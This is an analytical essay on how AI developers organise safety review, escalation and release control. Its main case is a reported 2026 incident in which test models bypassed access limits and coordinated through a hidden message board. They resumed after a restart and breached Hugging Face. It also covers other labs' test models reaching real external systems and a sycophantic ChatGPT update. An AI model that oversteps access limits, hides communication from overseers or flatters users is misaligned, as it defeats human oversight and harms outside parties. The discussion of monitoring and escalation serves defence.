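Checkers can also be too far from the work. In *How to Design a Safety Organization* (2006), David Woods, who studies how complex systems fail, used NASA as an example to set out four requirements for a safety organisation. It should be independent enough to challenge senior managers' assumptions, involved in everyday decisions, informed about how people really work, and informative, meaning that what it learns changes how managers see the risks.

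The first two requirements are in tension. Suppose a safety reviewer joins the team that runs dangerous tests. She hears about a weak point in the test environment over lunch, months before it would appear in a report. But after a year she has also helped design the tests, befriended the researchers, and come to share their view of which alarms don't matter. A reviewer who visits once a year stays more independent, but the researchers tell him less and he may not know what to ask.

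NASA's safety staff attended the meetings about Columbia but were not independent of the programme, whereas an outside auditor would not usually be in such meetings at all. Woods wanted a safety organisation to have its own funding, leaders chosen outside the programme, and a direct role in a limited set of routine decisions, such as waivers and readiness reviews. Its staff would learn about the work by taking part in it, and managers could not make those decisions without them.

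An AI developer could have reviewers attend the planning of every dangerous test but report to a manager outside research. The reviewers could receive monitoring alerts directly instead of waiting for the test team's summary, and the developer could move them to a different research team each year. A reviewer who has just arrived knows the new team's systems less well than the one who left, so a developer with few qualified reviewers might prefer to leave them in place for longer and have a colleague from another team re-examine some of their decisions.

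## Whether warnings reach someone who can stop the work

A reviewer who receives an alert can prevent harm only by stopping the work or telling someone who can. Between late May and early July 2026, OpenAI's staff noticed three times that models in training or under test were bypassing their access limits. After each warning, the models carried on or soon started again, and in July they broke into Hugging Face's systems.

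OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) on 26 August, alongside a longer technical report. The security firm CrowdStrike helped check the findings, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research independently investigated the models' behaviour. METR and Redwood Research examined alignment rather than how staff passed on warnings, so the account of who knew what is OpenAI's own.

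### Three warnings before the breach

Many copies of the models were running at once, each on its own task. They got out by exploiting flaws in a shared service for installing software, which they also used to leave messages for one another.

In late May, a group that OpenAI identifies only as "an internal team" saw a model using this improvised message board and several instances of unauthorised internet access. In principle, the team could report this under the incident response plan that OpenAI described in its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May. But it may not have been obvious that the plan applied. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that such behaviour does not always fit its usual categories of safety and security incidents.

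The second warning came on 27 June, when a security tool flagged unusual scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well models find and exploit software vulnerabilities. They found that the models were using the shared service as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that nobody needed to stop the test.

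This time the monitoring worked, people responded, and their diagnosis was largely right. OpenAI reports the advice but not the reasons for it. One plausible explanation is that models are supposed to attack software in ExploitGym, so an attack can look like expected behavior. The responders also did not yet know that the models had gained administrator access to the service the day before.

The advice of 27 June marks the clearest known point at which staff had evidence of the problem and considered stopping. This advice appears only in the technical report. The timeline in the shorter summary goes straight from 26 June to an outage on 4 July.

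The models caused that outage by using the service so heavily that it failed. On 5 July responders opened a security incident, found the administrator access, took the service offline and revoked the models' credentials. Over two days they blocked the routes they knew about and rebuilt the service. They also told the service's maker about the flaw. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

This was a quick and competent repair to a computer system, but it closed one particular hole, and the models were still inclined to look for another. The leaders in charge of the response would have seen this if they had known that copies with unrelated tasks had been cooperating for weeks. According to OpenAI, they were unaware of both the message board and the importance of the messages.

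On-call staff had known about the message board eight days earlier, but the information had not reached the leaders above them, either from them or from the team that saw the first signs in May. This complicates the argument for separating operations from research, because at least one of these failures happened within incident response, which is operational work.

### From the restart to the alert of 19 July

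Within about a day of the restart, the models had reached the internet again and built a new message board. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems while looking for answers to their test. OpenAI's staff had had about six weeks to act since the first sighting, two weeks since the advice to continue and four days since the restart.

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Nobody at OpenAI had yet connected the attack with the company's own test.

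OpenAI discovered its involvement in the attack on Hugging Face after a monitoring tool flagged unusual use of the shared service's credentials on 19 July. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the files the models had collected, and Hugging Face confirmed that its attacker had taken the same credentials. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

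Shutting down the models took longer than shutting down the test. By 23 July staff reported having stopped all work with the family of research models mainly responsible, and on 25 July the company halted training and use of the main model and its derivatives. On 29 July they found another version from the same family still running. This suggests nobody had a complete list of where the models were in use, so even a senior person with full authority could not have stopped them all on the first day.

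OpenAI's two accounts differ slightly on how much to expect of its staff. The summary says some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", while the technical report says "could have". Both add that this is clear in hindsight. That is a fair defence of the late-May team, who may have seen only a small part of what was happening, but a weaker defence of the restart, because responders had already found that the models had taken control of an internal service.

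### Why the test ran without production safeguards

OpenAI ran ExploitGym without the filters that stop its public models from helping with dangerous hacking. With the filters on, a capable model would look weak, and the company might release it with too little protection.

The test also ran without the standard instructions and software that customers' models have, and without a second system that reviews risky actions. After the breach, OpenAI measured how often models tried to compromise the infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. Testers still have some reason to leave these out, because anything that steers a model may also hide what it can do.

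The test needed to run without filters, but it could still have been monitored. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning and alerts a person does not change the score unless someone stops the run. OpenAI's existing monitors did not cover these evaluations because it had ranked other uses as riskier. A risk analysis of the test environment could have considered filtering and monitoring separately.

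OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This test favors the monitors, because researchers had improved them using what they learned from the incident. The page would also have come well after the warnings of late May and 27 June. Another alert would have helped only if the people on call had judged it differently from the earlier warnings, or if a rule had required them to pause.

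### New rules for escalation

OpenAI's remedy is to add a protocol for misaligned behaviour to its existing incident response plan. The technical report sets out four parts:

- **Triggers.** A list of behaviours that staff must escalate, with a severity level and a response for each. Examples are attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between models and breaking through another company's security controls.
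- **Reporting.** One procedure for assessing and passing on concerns, whether they come from automated monitoring or from an employee.
- **Responders.** A more specific statement of which teams must take part, including security and safety staff.
- **Decision rights.** Clarity about who may pause or end the work, isolate systems, contain the damage, notify outsiders and approve a restart.

The triggers would have applied in late May, because the team saw both unauthorised coordination and forbidden internet access. Its members would not have had to decide whether what they saw was important. The rules for the most severe alerts would also have changed the situation for the staff on call on 27 June, because those alerts now page people at any hour and anyone paged may end the experiment.

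Control over the restart may prove the most valuable of these powers. Stopping a live test on an ambiguous alert is hard, because the person who does it may turn out to be wrong and colleagues will lose their results. On 5 July the service was already down and everyone involved knew something had gone badly wrong, so someone with the sole right to approve a restart could simply have waited until the responders explained what the models had been doing.

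In August most of this was still a plan. OpenAI was developing the triggers and had promised to identify teams, which is a weaker commitment than naming a person.

### What OpenAI reported in November

Some of the plan was in operation by 18 November, when OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*. The paper divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with different safeguards for each. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI wrote that it could not yet depend on alignment alone to prevent harm during research, so it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring at that stage.

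This reverses the earlier order, in which customers' models had the strongest protection. OpenAI gives three reasons. Models in research have not finished their safety training or reviews. Researchers sometimes run them at a larger scale than any customer does, as when OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. Training also produces so many actions that nobody reviews each one.

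Responders no longer need the research team's help to stop an experiment, because Control Room, the system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds, acts on the computers that run the model. It works whether or not the researchers wrote a stop function into their own program.

An incident on 20 September tested the new alarms. A model working on a training task found a gap in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitors detected this within 15 minutes, much faster than in July, and a person began checking three minutes later. The run continued for about another two and a half hours, so most of the delay came after a person was already looking at the problem.

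The responders may have missed OpenAI's 30-minute limit for pausing, depending on how severe the alert was and when they understood it. The delay could have come from deciding what to do, stopping the run, or both. Control Room, which OpenAI announced in November, shortens only the time it takes to stop a run.

OpenAI was much more cautious about restarting than it had been in July. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for eleven days, until 1 October, compared with two days in July, even though this event was less harmful. It also added blocks in two independent layers. This is the best available sign that OpenAI changed how it decides to resume work, though a single case cannot establish a habit.

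OpenAI also changed how it decides which incidents to disclose. Any employee can nominate one, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. The company also looks for incidents itself and investigates failed safeguards even if they caused no damage. A team like the one in late May would now have a second way to draw attention to what it saw, but a decision to publish comes too late to stop a test. The Safety Advisory Group is also not an independent judge of what might embarrass the company, because the chief executive appoints its members.

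### Similar events at Anthropic and Meta

Like OpenAI's models, an Anthropic model reached an outside system during a test. In October Anthropic disclosed that the model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live US State Department website (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form and submitted that instead. The department processed none of the applications and said its systems had not been compromised. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

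The harm was far smaller than at Hugging Face, but the dates raise a similar question about warnings. The model filed applications in May and August. If someone at Anthropic noticed the first ones in May, the warning did not lead to a fix that prevented the later ones. If nobody noticed until a later review, there was no warning to pass on. Better escalation would address the first problem, and better monitoring would address the second.

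There is less public evidence about Meta. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) mentions that Meta and Anthropic had each reported events similar to OpenAI's. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, add that after the Hugging Face breach, developers quickly identified undiscovered or undisclosed incidents at other firms. Some of these companies may have had no warnings to pass on because they had not been looking for incidents.

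Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI paused some of its training in August, while Anthropic saw no need to. A pause may reflect greater caution or greater danger, so it is a poor measure of which company runs its tests more safely.

Such incidents happened at Anthropic, which has a Responsible Scaling Officer, and at OpenAI, which has no equivalent post. This is weak evidence that an officer with approval rights is not enough to prevent them. The incidents cannot show which arrangement works better, because nobody outside the companies knows how many tests each ran or how dangerous the tests were.

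Better monitoring can also make escalation harder, because it produces more alerts to review. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites an Axios report from September that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected model behavior. Reviewing 20,000 episodes at ten minutes each would take more than 3,300 hours, or nearly two years of one person's work. Companies therefore have to decide in advance which alerts a person sees first, and a mistake in that ordering can keep a serious warning from reaching anyone who could act on it.

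### Tumbler Ridge

People in charge can also receive a warning and not act on it. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a secondary school. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account for descriptions of gun violence.

The *Wall Street Journal* reported that about a dozen employees discussed the account and that some urged the company's leaders to alert the Canadian police. The leaders decided against it. OpenAI banned the account but contacted the police only after the attack. It said the account had not met its standard for a referral, which was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm.

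This warning came from running a product used by the public, and it got much further than the warnings about ExploitGym. Monitoring detected the account, staff recognised the danger, and their concern reached people with the power to act. If anything failed, it was the standard those people applied or their judgement in applying it, so clearer reporting lines would not have changed the result.

There were reasons for a strict standard. OpenAI said it also had to consider users' privacy and the distress an unnecessary police visit can cause a young person and their family. Suppose that one in 1,000 accounts flagged for violent writing belongs to a future attacker, and that reviewers recognise nine in ten of these people but wrongly suspect one in twenty of the others. Out of 10,000 flagged accounts, they would refer nine future attackers and about 500 people who would never have attacked anyone.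 The true figures are unknown, but somebody has to decide how many mistaken referrals are acceptable, and neither researchers nor engineers have special authority to decide this.

Later that February, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had relaxed the standard. A user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time before the company will consider a referral. Specialists in mental health and behaviour help assess difficult cases. OpenAI promised the Canadian police a direct contact. It also promised to get better at detecting banned users who return, because the attacker had opened a second account. The company said it would have referred the first account under the new rules. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April.

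A referral might not have prevented the attack. The police already knew the attacker, and had once removed guns from the family's home and later returned them. They might have connected the writing with that history, or found no grounds to intervene.

Of the three arrangements, independent checking could help most in a case like this. A head of operations would have faced the same choice under the same standard, and researchers had no particular role in the decision. But a reviewer who re-examined a sample of declined referrals every month would have had about eight months to ask whether the standard was too narrow.

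### The July events under the three arrangements

No developer has run the same test under different structures, so any answer about what would have stopped the July breach is inference. The table shows what each structure might have changed at the four points where someone could have intervened.

| Moment | Separate head of operations | Safety inside research teams | Independent checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
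| Late May: a team sees forbidden internet access | Could close the environment, if the team knew to report it | The team could halt its own run at once, but not other teams' runs | Would learn of it only by attending meetings or reading logs |
| 27 June: on-call staff advise continuing | Could have set a rule that any escape pauses the test | The test's designers could have explained that cooperation was not part of it | Could have required a second opinion before the test went on |
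| 7 July: tests resume | Could have refused until monitoring was in place | Might have foreseen that the models would try again, but wanted the results | Could have withheld approval until someone explained the models' behaviour |
| 8 to 19 July: models reach outside systems | Could have had staff watching outgoing traffic day and night | Little advantage unless researchers were watching the runs | Little advantage, since most checks come before or after a test |

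A separate head of operations would probably have helped most with the gaps in monitoring. Someone responsible for every dangerous test would have had a reason to ask why ExploitGym ran without monitors that the company already used elsewhere. But the decision of 27 June is evidence against this arrangement, because people doing operational work saw the warning, understood much of it and let the test continue. They may have needed to know more about how models behave, as operators do with any new kind of hazard.

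OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board during the incident were among these 198. When models could not solve a task by the intended route, they tried increasingly risky routes. A research team that was also responsible for the safety of its tests might have removed the unsolved tasks or limited how long a model could keep trying. It would not have needed an alert, because researchers already had the results of earlier tests. But the same team would have wanted to keep the hardest tasks, because they reveal the most about a new model.

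The case for integration also depends on who saw the first signs in May. If they were researchers, then people close to the models noticed the problem and it still was not escalated. Either way, these events are a poor test of the merged structure, because research and safety came under one leader only in July.

An independent authority would have had its best chance to intervene on 7 July. If it had been responsible for the rule that these tests run without internet access, the restart would have needed its approval, and it would have lost nothing by waiting another week. It could also have asked for evidence that the models were contained, instead of leaving others to prove that they were not. But it would have needed to know about the message board, and OpenAI's own leaders did not. If it had seen only the incident summary, it might also have approved the restart.

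A different structure therefore seems most likely to have changed the outcome at the restart, although a simpler measure might have worked under any structure. If OpenAI had required staff to pause a test whenever a model crossed a boundary, and to keep it paused until someone could explain why the model had done so, ExploitGym would have stopped on 27 June. The on-call staff would not have had to judge how serious the behaviour was. The structure would still have affected whether anyone wrote such a rule and whether OpenAI kept it after the first few disruptive false alarms.

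### Evidence that would settle the question

OpenAI's internal messages from late May to 7 July could resolve much of the uncertainty. If the first team told nobody because it had no clear place to report, better triggers and training might be enough. If it told a research manager who wanted the run to continue, the case for independence would be stronger. If it told security staff who did not see the significance, the company needed more shared expertise, and a new department might have made that harder. Knowing the reasoning behind the advice of 27 June and who approved the restart would also help.

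An outside investigator may never see those messages. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that California officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation. GovAI thinks the voluntary inquiries left important questions open. It recommends that governments require independent investigations of serious incidents and specify which data developers must keep.

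It also recommends that developers report near misses, including those in training, evaluation and internal use. The sighting in late May and the alert of 27 June were near misses at the time. If several developers reported such events in the same form, researchers could compare how long each took to stop the work after the first sighting. They would also need each developer's number of tests and false alarms, because a company that stops work at the slightest signal would otherwise look safest.

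Some of this evidence could come from people already working inside the companies. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess the company's alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The arrangements cover disputes, cooling-off periods and discussions with employees. The assessors could ask engineers on the night rota what became of the last ten warnings they raised, and compare the answers with the logs.

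Developers could also test escalation without waiting for an accident. Someone outside the research and response teams could plant harmless signs of an escape in a test environment, at times nobody else knows, and record who notices, whom they tell and how long the run continues. If staff paused the run within half an hour in all of 30 such drills, the company could be 95% confident that they would miss that limit less than about 10% of the time. That figure would apply only to warnings resembling the planted ones. A company with two differently organised research groups could run the same drills in both, giving the first direct comparison of how staff respond to warnings under different structures.

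## Whether releases and routine running need their own specialists

The Hugging Face breach began in a dangerous test, but most work on a model in service is more ordinary. Staff retrain it slightly, edit its instructions, replace server software or publish a new version of an app. Knowledge of model risks does not seem to carry over to this work. OpenAI and Anthropic both made mistakes in it in 2025 and 2026 despite their strong safety research, and so did xAI, which had published far less research.

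The lapses had different causes. Sometimes staff did not know about a hazard, or knew about it but had no procedure requiring anyone to check for it. In other cases a procedure existed, but nobody was responsible for making sure people followed it. Staff can also have the knowledge, the procedure and the authority, and still run out of time.

### The flattering ChatGPT update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and completed the release the next day. The updated model flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

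According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when staff tested them separately. One change rewarded the model in training for answers users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests of behaviour, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety evaluations that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users, so they did not apply, and OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. Some of the expert testers who spent time talking to each new model said that this one felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable figures than to these few testers' impressions and released the model,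 which it later called "the wrong call".

Researchers had described the fault years earlier. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic found that larger language models were more likely to repeat a user's opinions back to them. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and colleagues, also mostly at Anthropic, found sycophancy in five AI assistants and showed that people sometimes prefer a well-written flattering answer to a correct one. OpenAI's model behavior specification discouraged sycophancy, and the company's staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. They were also studying users' emotional reliance on models, but nobody had yet turned that research into a release test.

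The 2023 study also helps explain why the good figures meant so little. OpenAI relied partly on users' ratings both to train the model and to judge the result. If people sometimes reward flattery, the training and the trial share that bias, so the trial can't independently confirm the result.

Average ratings can hide rare harm as well. Suppose one user in 5,000 makes a dangerous decision because the model agreed with it. A trial with 10,000 users would include about two such people, and both might give the model a thumbs-up. A release to 500 million users would include about 100,000.

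The people running ChatGPT did fairly well once the update was out. They watched user feedback and internal signals over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see a problem with the model's behavior. Late that night they changed its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's first message, to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

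OpenAI therefore had the knowledge and reacted within days, but it lacked a procedure for turning research into a release test and a rule for what to do when testers' impressions conflicted with the figures. To address both, it added tests for sycophancy and now lets problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality block a release, even if the only evidence is a tester's impression. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early. OpenAI had released this update without notice because it expected little change, and it promised to announce even subtle updates in future.

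Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's explanation of a fault in a model's personality to a good engineering report on a service outage. The comparison is apt, but an outage report would usually assign each fix to someone. OpenAI promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch without saying who would approve it.

### Grok's altered instructions

xAI had two lapses with Grok, its chatbot on the social network X, that had little to do with research. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed Grok's system prompt. For several hours Grok answered unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI announced the next day that the change was unauthorised and that whoever made it had circumvented the company's review process.

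xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team. It had already had a warning in February, when a co-founder blamed an employee for an earlier unapproved edit to the prompt.

On the evening of 7 July, xAI released a code change that accidentally restored some discarded instructions for Grok not to worry about offending people and to match the tone of the posts it was answering. Grok repeated users' extremist views and praised Hitler. The faulty code stayed live for 16 hours. xAI apologised on 12 July, removed the old instructions, rebuilt the system around them and promised to publish the new prompt.

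In May xAI had a procedure but had not made it binding, since one person could bypass it in the middle of the night. In July it seems to have lacked a test of how Grok would behave after the change, and it then took most of a day to act. The promises xAI made in May offered limited protection, because a published prompt does not show instructions that other code adds later, and the monitoring team, if it was already at work in July, did not prevent the fault from lasting 16 hours.

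xAI's thin record of safety research does not explain these failures well. A developer does not need research to know that one employee should not be able to rewrite a chatbot's instructions alone. Preventing the July fault took slightly more understanding of models, because someone had to foresee how the old instructions would combine with hostile posts. But running the new code on a sample of real posts would probably have been enough to catch it.

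### Two periods of poor answers at Anthropic

Anthropic had the research that xAI lacked. By September 2025 it also had a head of reliability, Todd Underwood, so its case is a useful test of whether both kinds of expertise are enough.

On 5 August 2025, Anthropic's systems began misrouting about 0.8% of requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for a version that could handle much longer texts. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) reports that a routine change on 29 August to how the company spread requests among its servers made this much worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests were misrouted. Over the whole period, about 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong servers.

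Two more bugs appeared in late August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The other appeared when engineers removed a workaround they had added in December 2024 for a fault in how the model chose its next word. They believed they had fixed the underlying cause of that fault, but the workaround had also been hiding this bug.

Anthropic fixed the misrouting on 4 September, 30 days after it began, and finished rolling out the fix on 18 September. The company blamed the delay partly on its evaluations, which did not detect the problem users were reporting. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a faulty system could still score well on the evaluations.

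Chance variation in an evaluation's score can hide a fault that affects many requests. Suppose an evaluation has 1,000 questions and the model normally answers 80% correctly. Chance alone moves the score by about 1.3 percentage points between runs (the standard error, √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000)). If a fault affects 0.8% of requests and all of them fail, the score falls by about 0.6 points, which nobody would notice. If it affects 16% but the model recovers in nine cases out of ten, the score falls by about 1.3 points, which still looks like chance. An evaluation run on separate test servers would show no fall.

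The engineers also had no good way to connect complaints with recent changes. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but nobody immediately linked the increase to that day's change to the servers. Privacy rules made the cause harder to find by limiting when engineers could read users' conversations. Anthropic had good reason for those rules, but someone senior has to accept that they slow repairs.

Anthropic mainly lacked a procedure for checking the live system and tracing a fault back to a change. It promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous testing of the systems that customers use and better tools for investigating complaints. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a programmer, Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which are small automatic checks of individual pieces of code. He noted that Anthropic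 planned to rely more on evaluations instead. His worry is fair, since evaluations had just missed the fault, although Anthropic also added a check for unexpected characters before each release.

Claude Code's answers got worse again in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the decline to three changes:

| Change | Time live | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
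| Less reasoning by default | 4 March to 7 April | To shorten waits that made the program seem frozen | Users found the model less intelligent |
| Deleting old reasoning when a user returned after an hour | 26 March to 10 April | To make it quicker and cheaper to resume work | A bug kept deleting it at every turn, so the model became forgetful |
| An instruction to write short answers | 16 to 20 April | To make a new model less wordy | Its programming got worse, with a 3% fall on one evaluation |

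The first change was a deliberate trade-off. Anthropic's tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits, but the company misjudged whether users cared more about intelligence or speed. A release specialist would have had no obvious reason to object.

The second was an ordinary bug, but it got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce, and many employees were using a different version from the one customers had. Finding the cause took more than a week. In this case Anthropic had plenty of procedures but didn't know how its product was behaving for customers.

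Anthropic had tested the third change for several weeks, but the tests were too narrow. It found the 3% fall only after running a broader set and removing lines from the prompt one at a time to see what each did. It now runs a broad set of evaluations on every change to Claude Code's system prompt. For changes that might make the model less capable, it also plans trial periods and gradual releases. Anthropic was tightening its control of prompt edits eleven months after xAI had promised to do the same, though Anthropic's edits, unlike xAI's, had been authorised.

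Fifty days passed between the first change and Anthropic's full explanation. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argues that developers need information during an incident instead of a detailed account weeks later.

These problems made answers worse without making them dangerous, but they matter for safety because safety instructions and filters pass through the same systems. A bug that discards a model's earlier reasoning could discard the part that led it to leave a customer's backups alone.

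### Anthropic's accidental disclosures

In late March 2026, Anthropic left close to 3,000 unpublished files open to the public. Fortune (2026) found among them a draft announcement in which the company warned that Mythos, a powerful new model, posed unprecedented cybersecurity risks. The security publication BeyondMachines dates the exposure to 26 March and attributes it to a wrong setting in the software that manages the company's web content.

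On 31 March, a routine update of Claude Code included an internal debugging file that exposed the program's full source code. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports that the code was widely copied within hours, so withdrawing the update could not undo the disclosure. Anthropic said that no sensitive customer data had leaked and called the incident a packaging problem "caused by human error, not a security breach".

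Human error explains how the file got into the update but not why nothing stopped it before publication. An automatic check that rejects unexpected files would not depend on anyone's attention. Outside analysts cited by BeyondMachines say an early version of Claude Code exposed its code in a similar way in February 2025. If they are right, Anthropic had known about this hazard for a year and needed someone responsible for turning the first fix into a permanent check.

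Anthropic's test environments also had faults. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model might have reached the internet. McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, reports that Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude had broken into outside organisations' real systems, or about one in 47,000 runs. The earliest was in April, so it went unnoticed for roughly three months.

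OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, attributes the incidents to wrongly configured test environments. In a letter to Congress, Anthropic likewise described them as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) notes that the company later backed away from this letter and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed it could have handled the matter better.

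The wording matters for deciding who should run such tests. If a wrong setting was the whole cause, a specialist who checked each environment before use could have prevented the incidents. If the model also continued despite having reason to suspect that its target was real, researchers need to study why. The same incident can involve both problems. Either way, Anthropic lacked a reliable check that its environments were closed, and nobody read the logs soon enough.

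### The intrusion of October 2026

In October 2026 a cybersecurity start-up called Cathedral got into some of Anthropic's internal systems while taking part in Anthropic's bug bounty, a programme that rewards outsiders for finding weaknesses. Former members of the US Department of Government Efficiency founded Cathedral, which sells AI security tools to government and business. The companies agree on much of what happened but not on how serious it was.

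*Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) summarises Cathedral's account, which comes from a draft report that the *Washington Post* obtained. According to Cathedral, its AI agents took less than 12 hours to find ways to sensitive information, including meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal messages. They did this through weaknesses in business software that Anthropic had bought from other companies. Cathedral called the result a "wake-up call for every company in America", and said it had looked at as little data as possible.

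Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had reached a limited part of its sales, human resources and IT systems, including business contacts and some basic user account records. It said they had not reached customers' conversations with Claude, its AI systems' code or its model weights. The researchers had first tried for several days to break into software that Anthropic wrote itself, but failed.

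凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026) adds that, by Anthropic's account, its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and staff cut off access the same day. Staff disabled the affected software until its suppliers confirmed they had fixed it, and found no sign anyone else had used the weaknesses. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done.

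Each company had a reason to present the facts as it did. Cathedral sells protection against such attacks, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the report for the *Post*. He thought Cathedral had found significant problems and that Anthropic could have managed its outside suppliers better, though he acknowledged that many companies struggle with this.

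Anthropic already knew that a supplier's software can let in an intruder. Security staff everywhere know this, and an employee who resigned publicly in September had criticised the company for relying on conventional commercial software. Earlier in the year, Tom's Hardware reports, outsiders had used the restricted Mythos model with information from a breach at Mercor, a supplier. The weak point was the procedure for vetting and limiting suppliers' software, and perhaps who was responsible for it, since every department that buys a tool adds to the risk. Anthropic responded quickly, which reflects well on the people who run its monitoring. Speed will matter more as attacks get faster, because an intruder who needs less than 12 hours can start after the office closes and finish before it opens.

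### Who could have caught the lapses

Most of these lapses began when somebody changed a live system, as is usual in software. Google's 2016 book *Site Reliability Engineering* attributes roughly 70% of outages to such changes. This is a good reason to employ people whose whole job is to control changes. But many of the faults were hard to recognise as faults, which is a reason to bring in people who understand how models behave.

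| Lapse | What a specialist in change control could have done | What a researcher closer to the release could have done |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Held the update until someone had resolved the testers' doubts | Warned that training on users' ratings rewards flattery, and written a test for it |
| Grok, May 2025 | Made it impossible for one person to alter the prompt | Very little |
| Grok, July 2025 | Released the code to a few accounts first and reversed it automatically | Predicted how the old instructions would affect replies to hostile posts |
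| Claude, August 2025 | Compared complaints with a log of recent changes | Designed an evaluation sensitive enough to detect occasional bad answers |
| Claude Code, spring 2026 | Spaced out the changes and had staff use the public version | Tested each line of the prompt separately before the release |
| Disclosures, March 2026 | Blocked any release that contained unexpected files | Very little |
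| Intrusion, October 2026 | Kept a list of suppliers' software and limited what each product could reach | Used the company's own models to look for weaknesses first |

The GPT-4o update is the best argument for having researchers handle releases. A release specialist who followed the rules would have seen good test results and a successful trial, and would probably have approved the update. Somebody who knew the research on sycophancy could have explained why the trial was misleading. Researchers also have habits that releases need, such as changing one thing at a time and asking whether a test could have detected the problem.

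However, OpenAI already had staff who had discussed sycophancy and testers who sensed that something was wrong. Moving more researchers into the release team would have helped only if one of them could have stopped the update or insisted on a test. A head of releases with a firm rule against releasing with unresolved doubts might have held the update back without understanding the cause.

Anthropic's record includes evidence against both sides. The company released a debugging file by mistake despite having excellent researchers. It also had a head of reliability and several layers of review, but a bug still deleted Claude's reasoning. Conventional monitoring may not help much with such faults, because it typically counts a request as successful if the server answers promptly, even if the answer is forgetful or flattering.

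Some of the necessary expertise belongs to neither group. The bug that Anthropic uncovered by removing its workaround was in a shortcut for finding the most likely next words, which sometimes gave completely wrong results on Google's chips. Neither a safety researcher nor a release manager would be likely to find it. Anthropic ran Claude on three kinds of chip, and each needed engineers who knew it well.

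The case for specialists is strongest for faults that anyone who looked would recognise, such as an unapproved edit, a file that should not be there or a supplier's program with too much access. Catching these required somebody to look every time. When bad behaviour is hard to recognise, specialists depend on researchers to tell them what to measure. The GPT-4o case suggests that researchers should give the release team a test for each fault they have good reason to expect, and that somebody should be responsible for asking for it.

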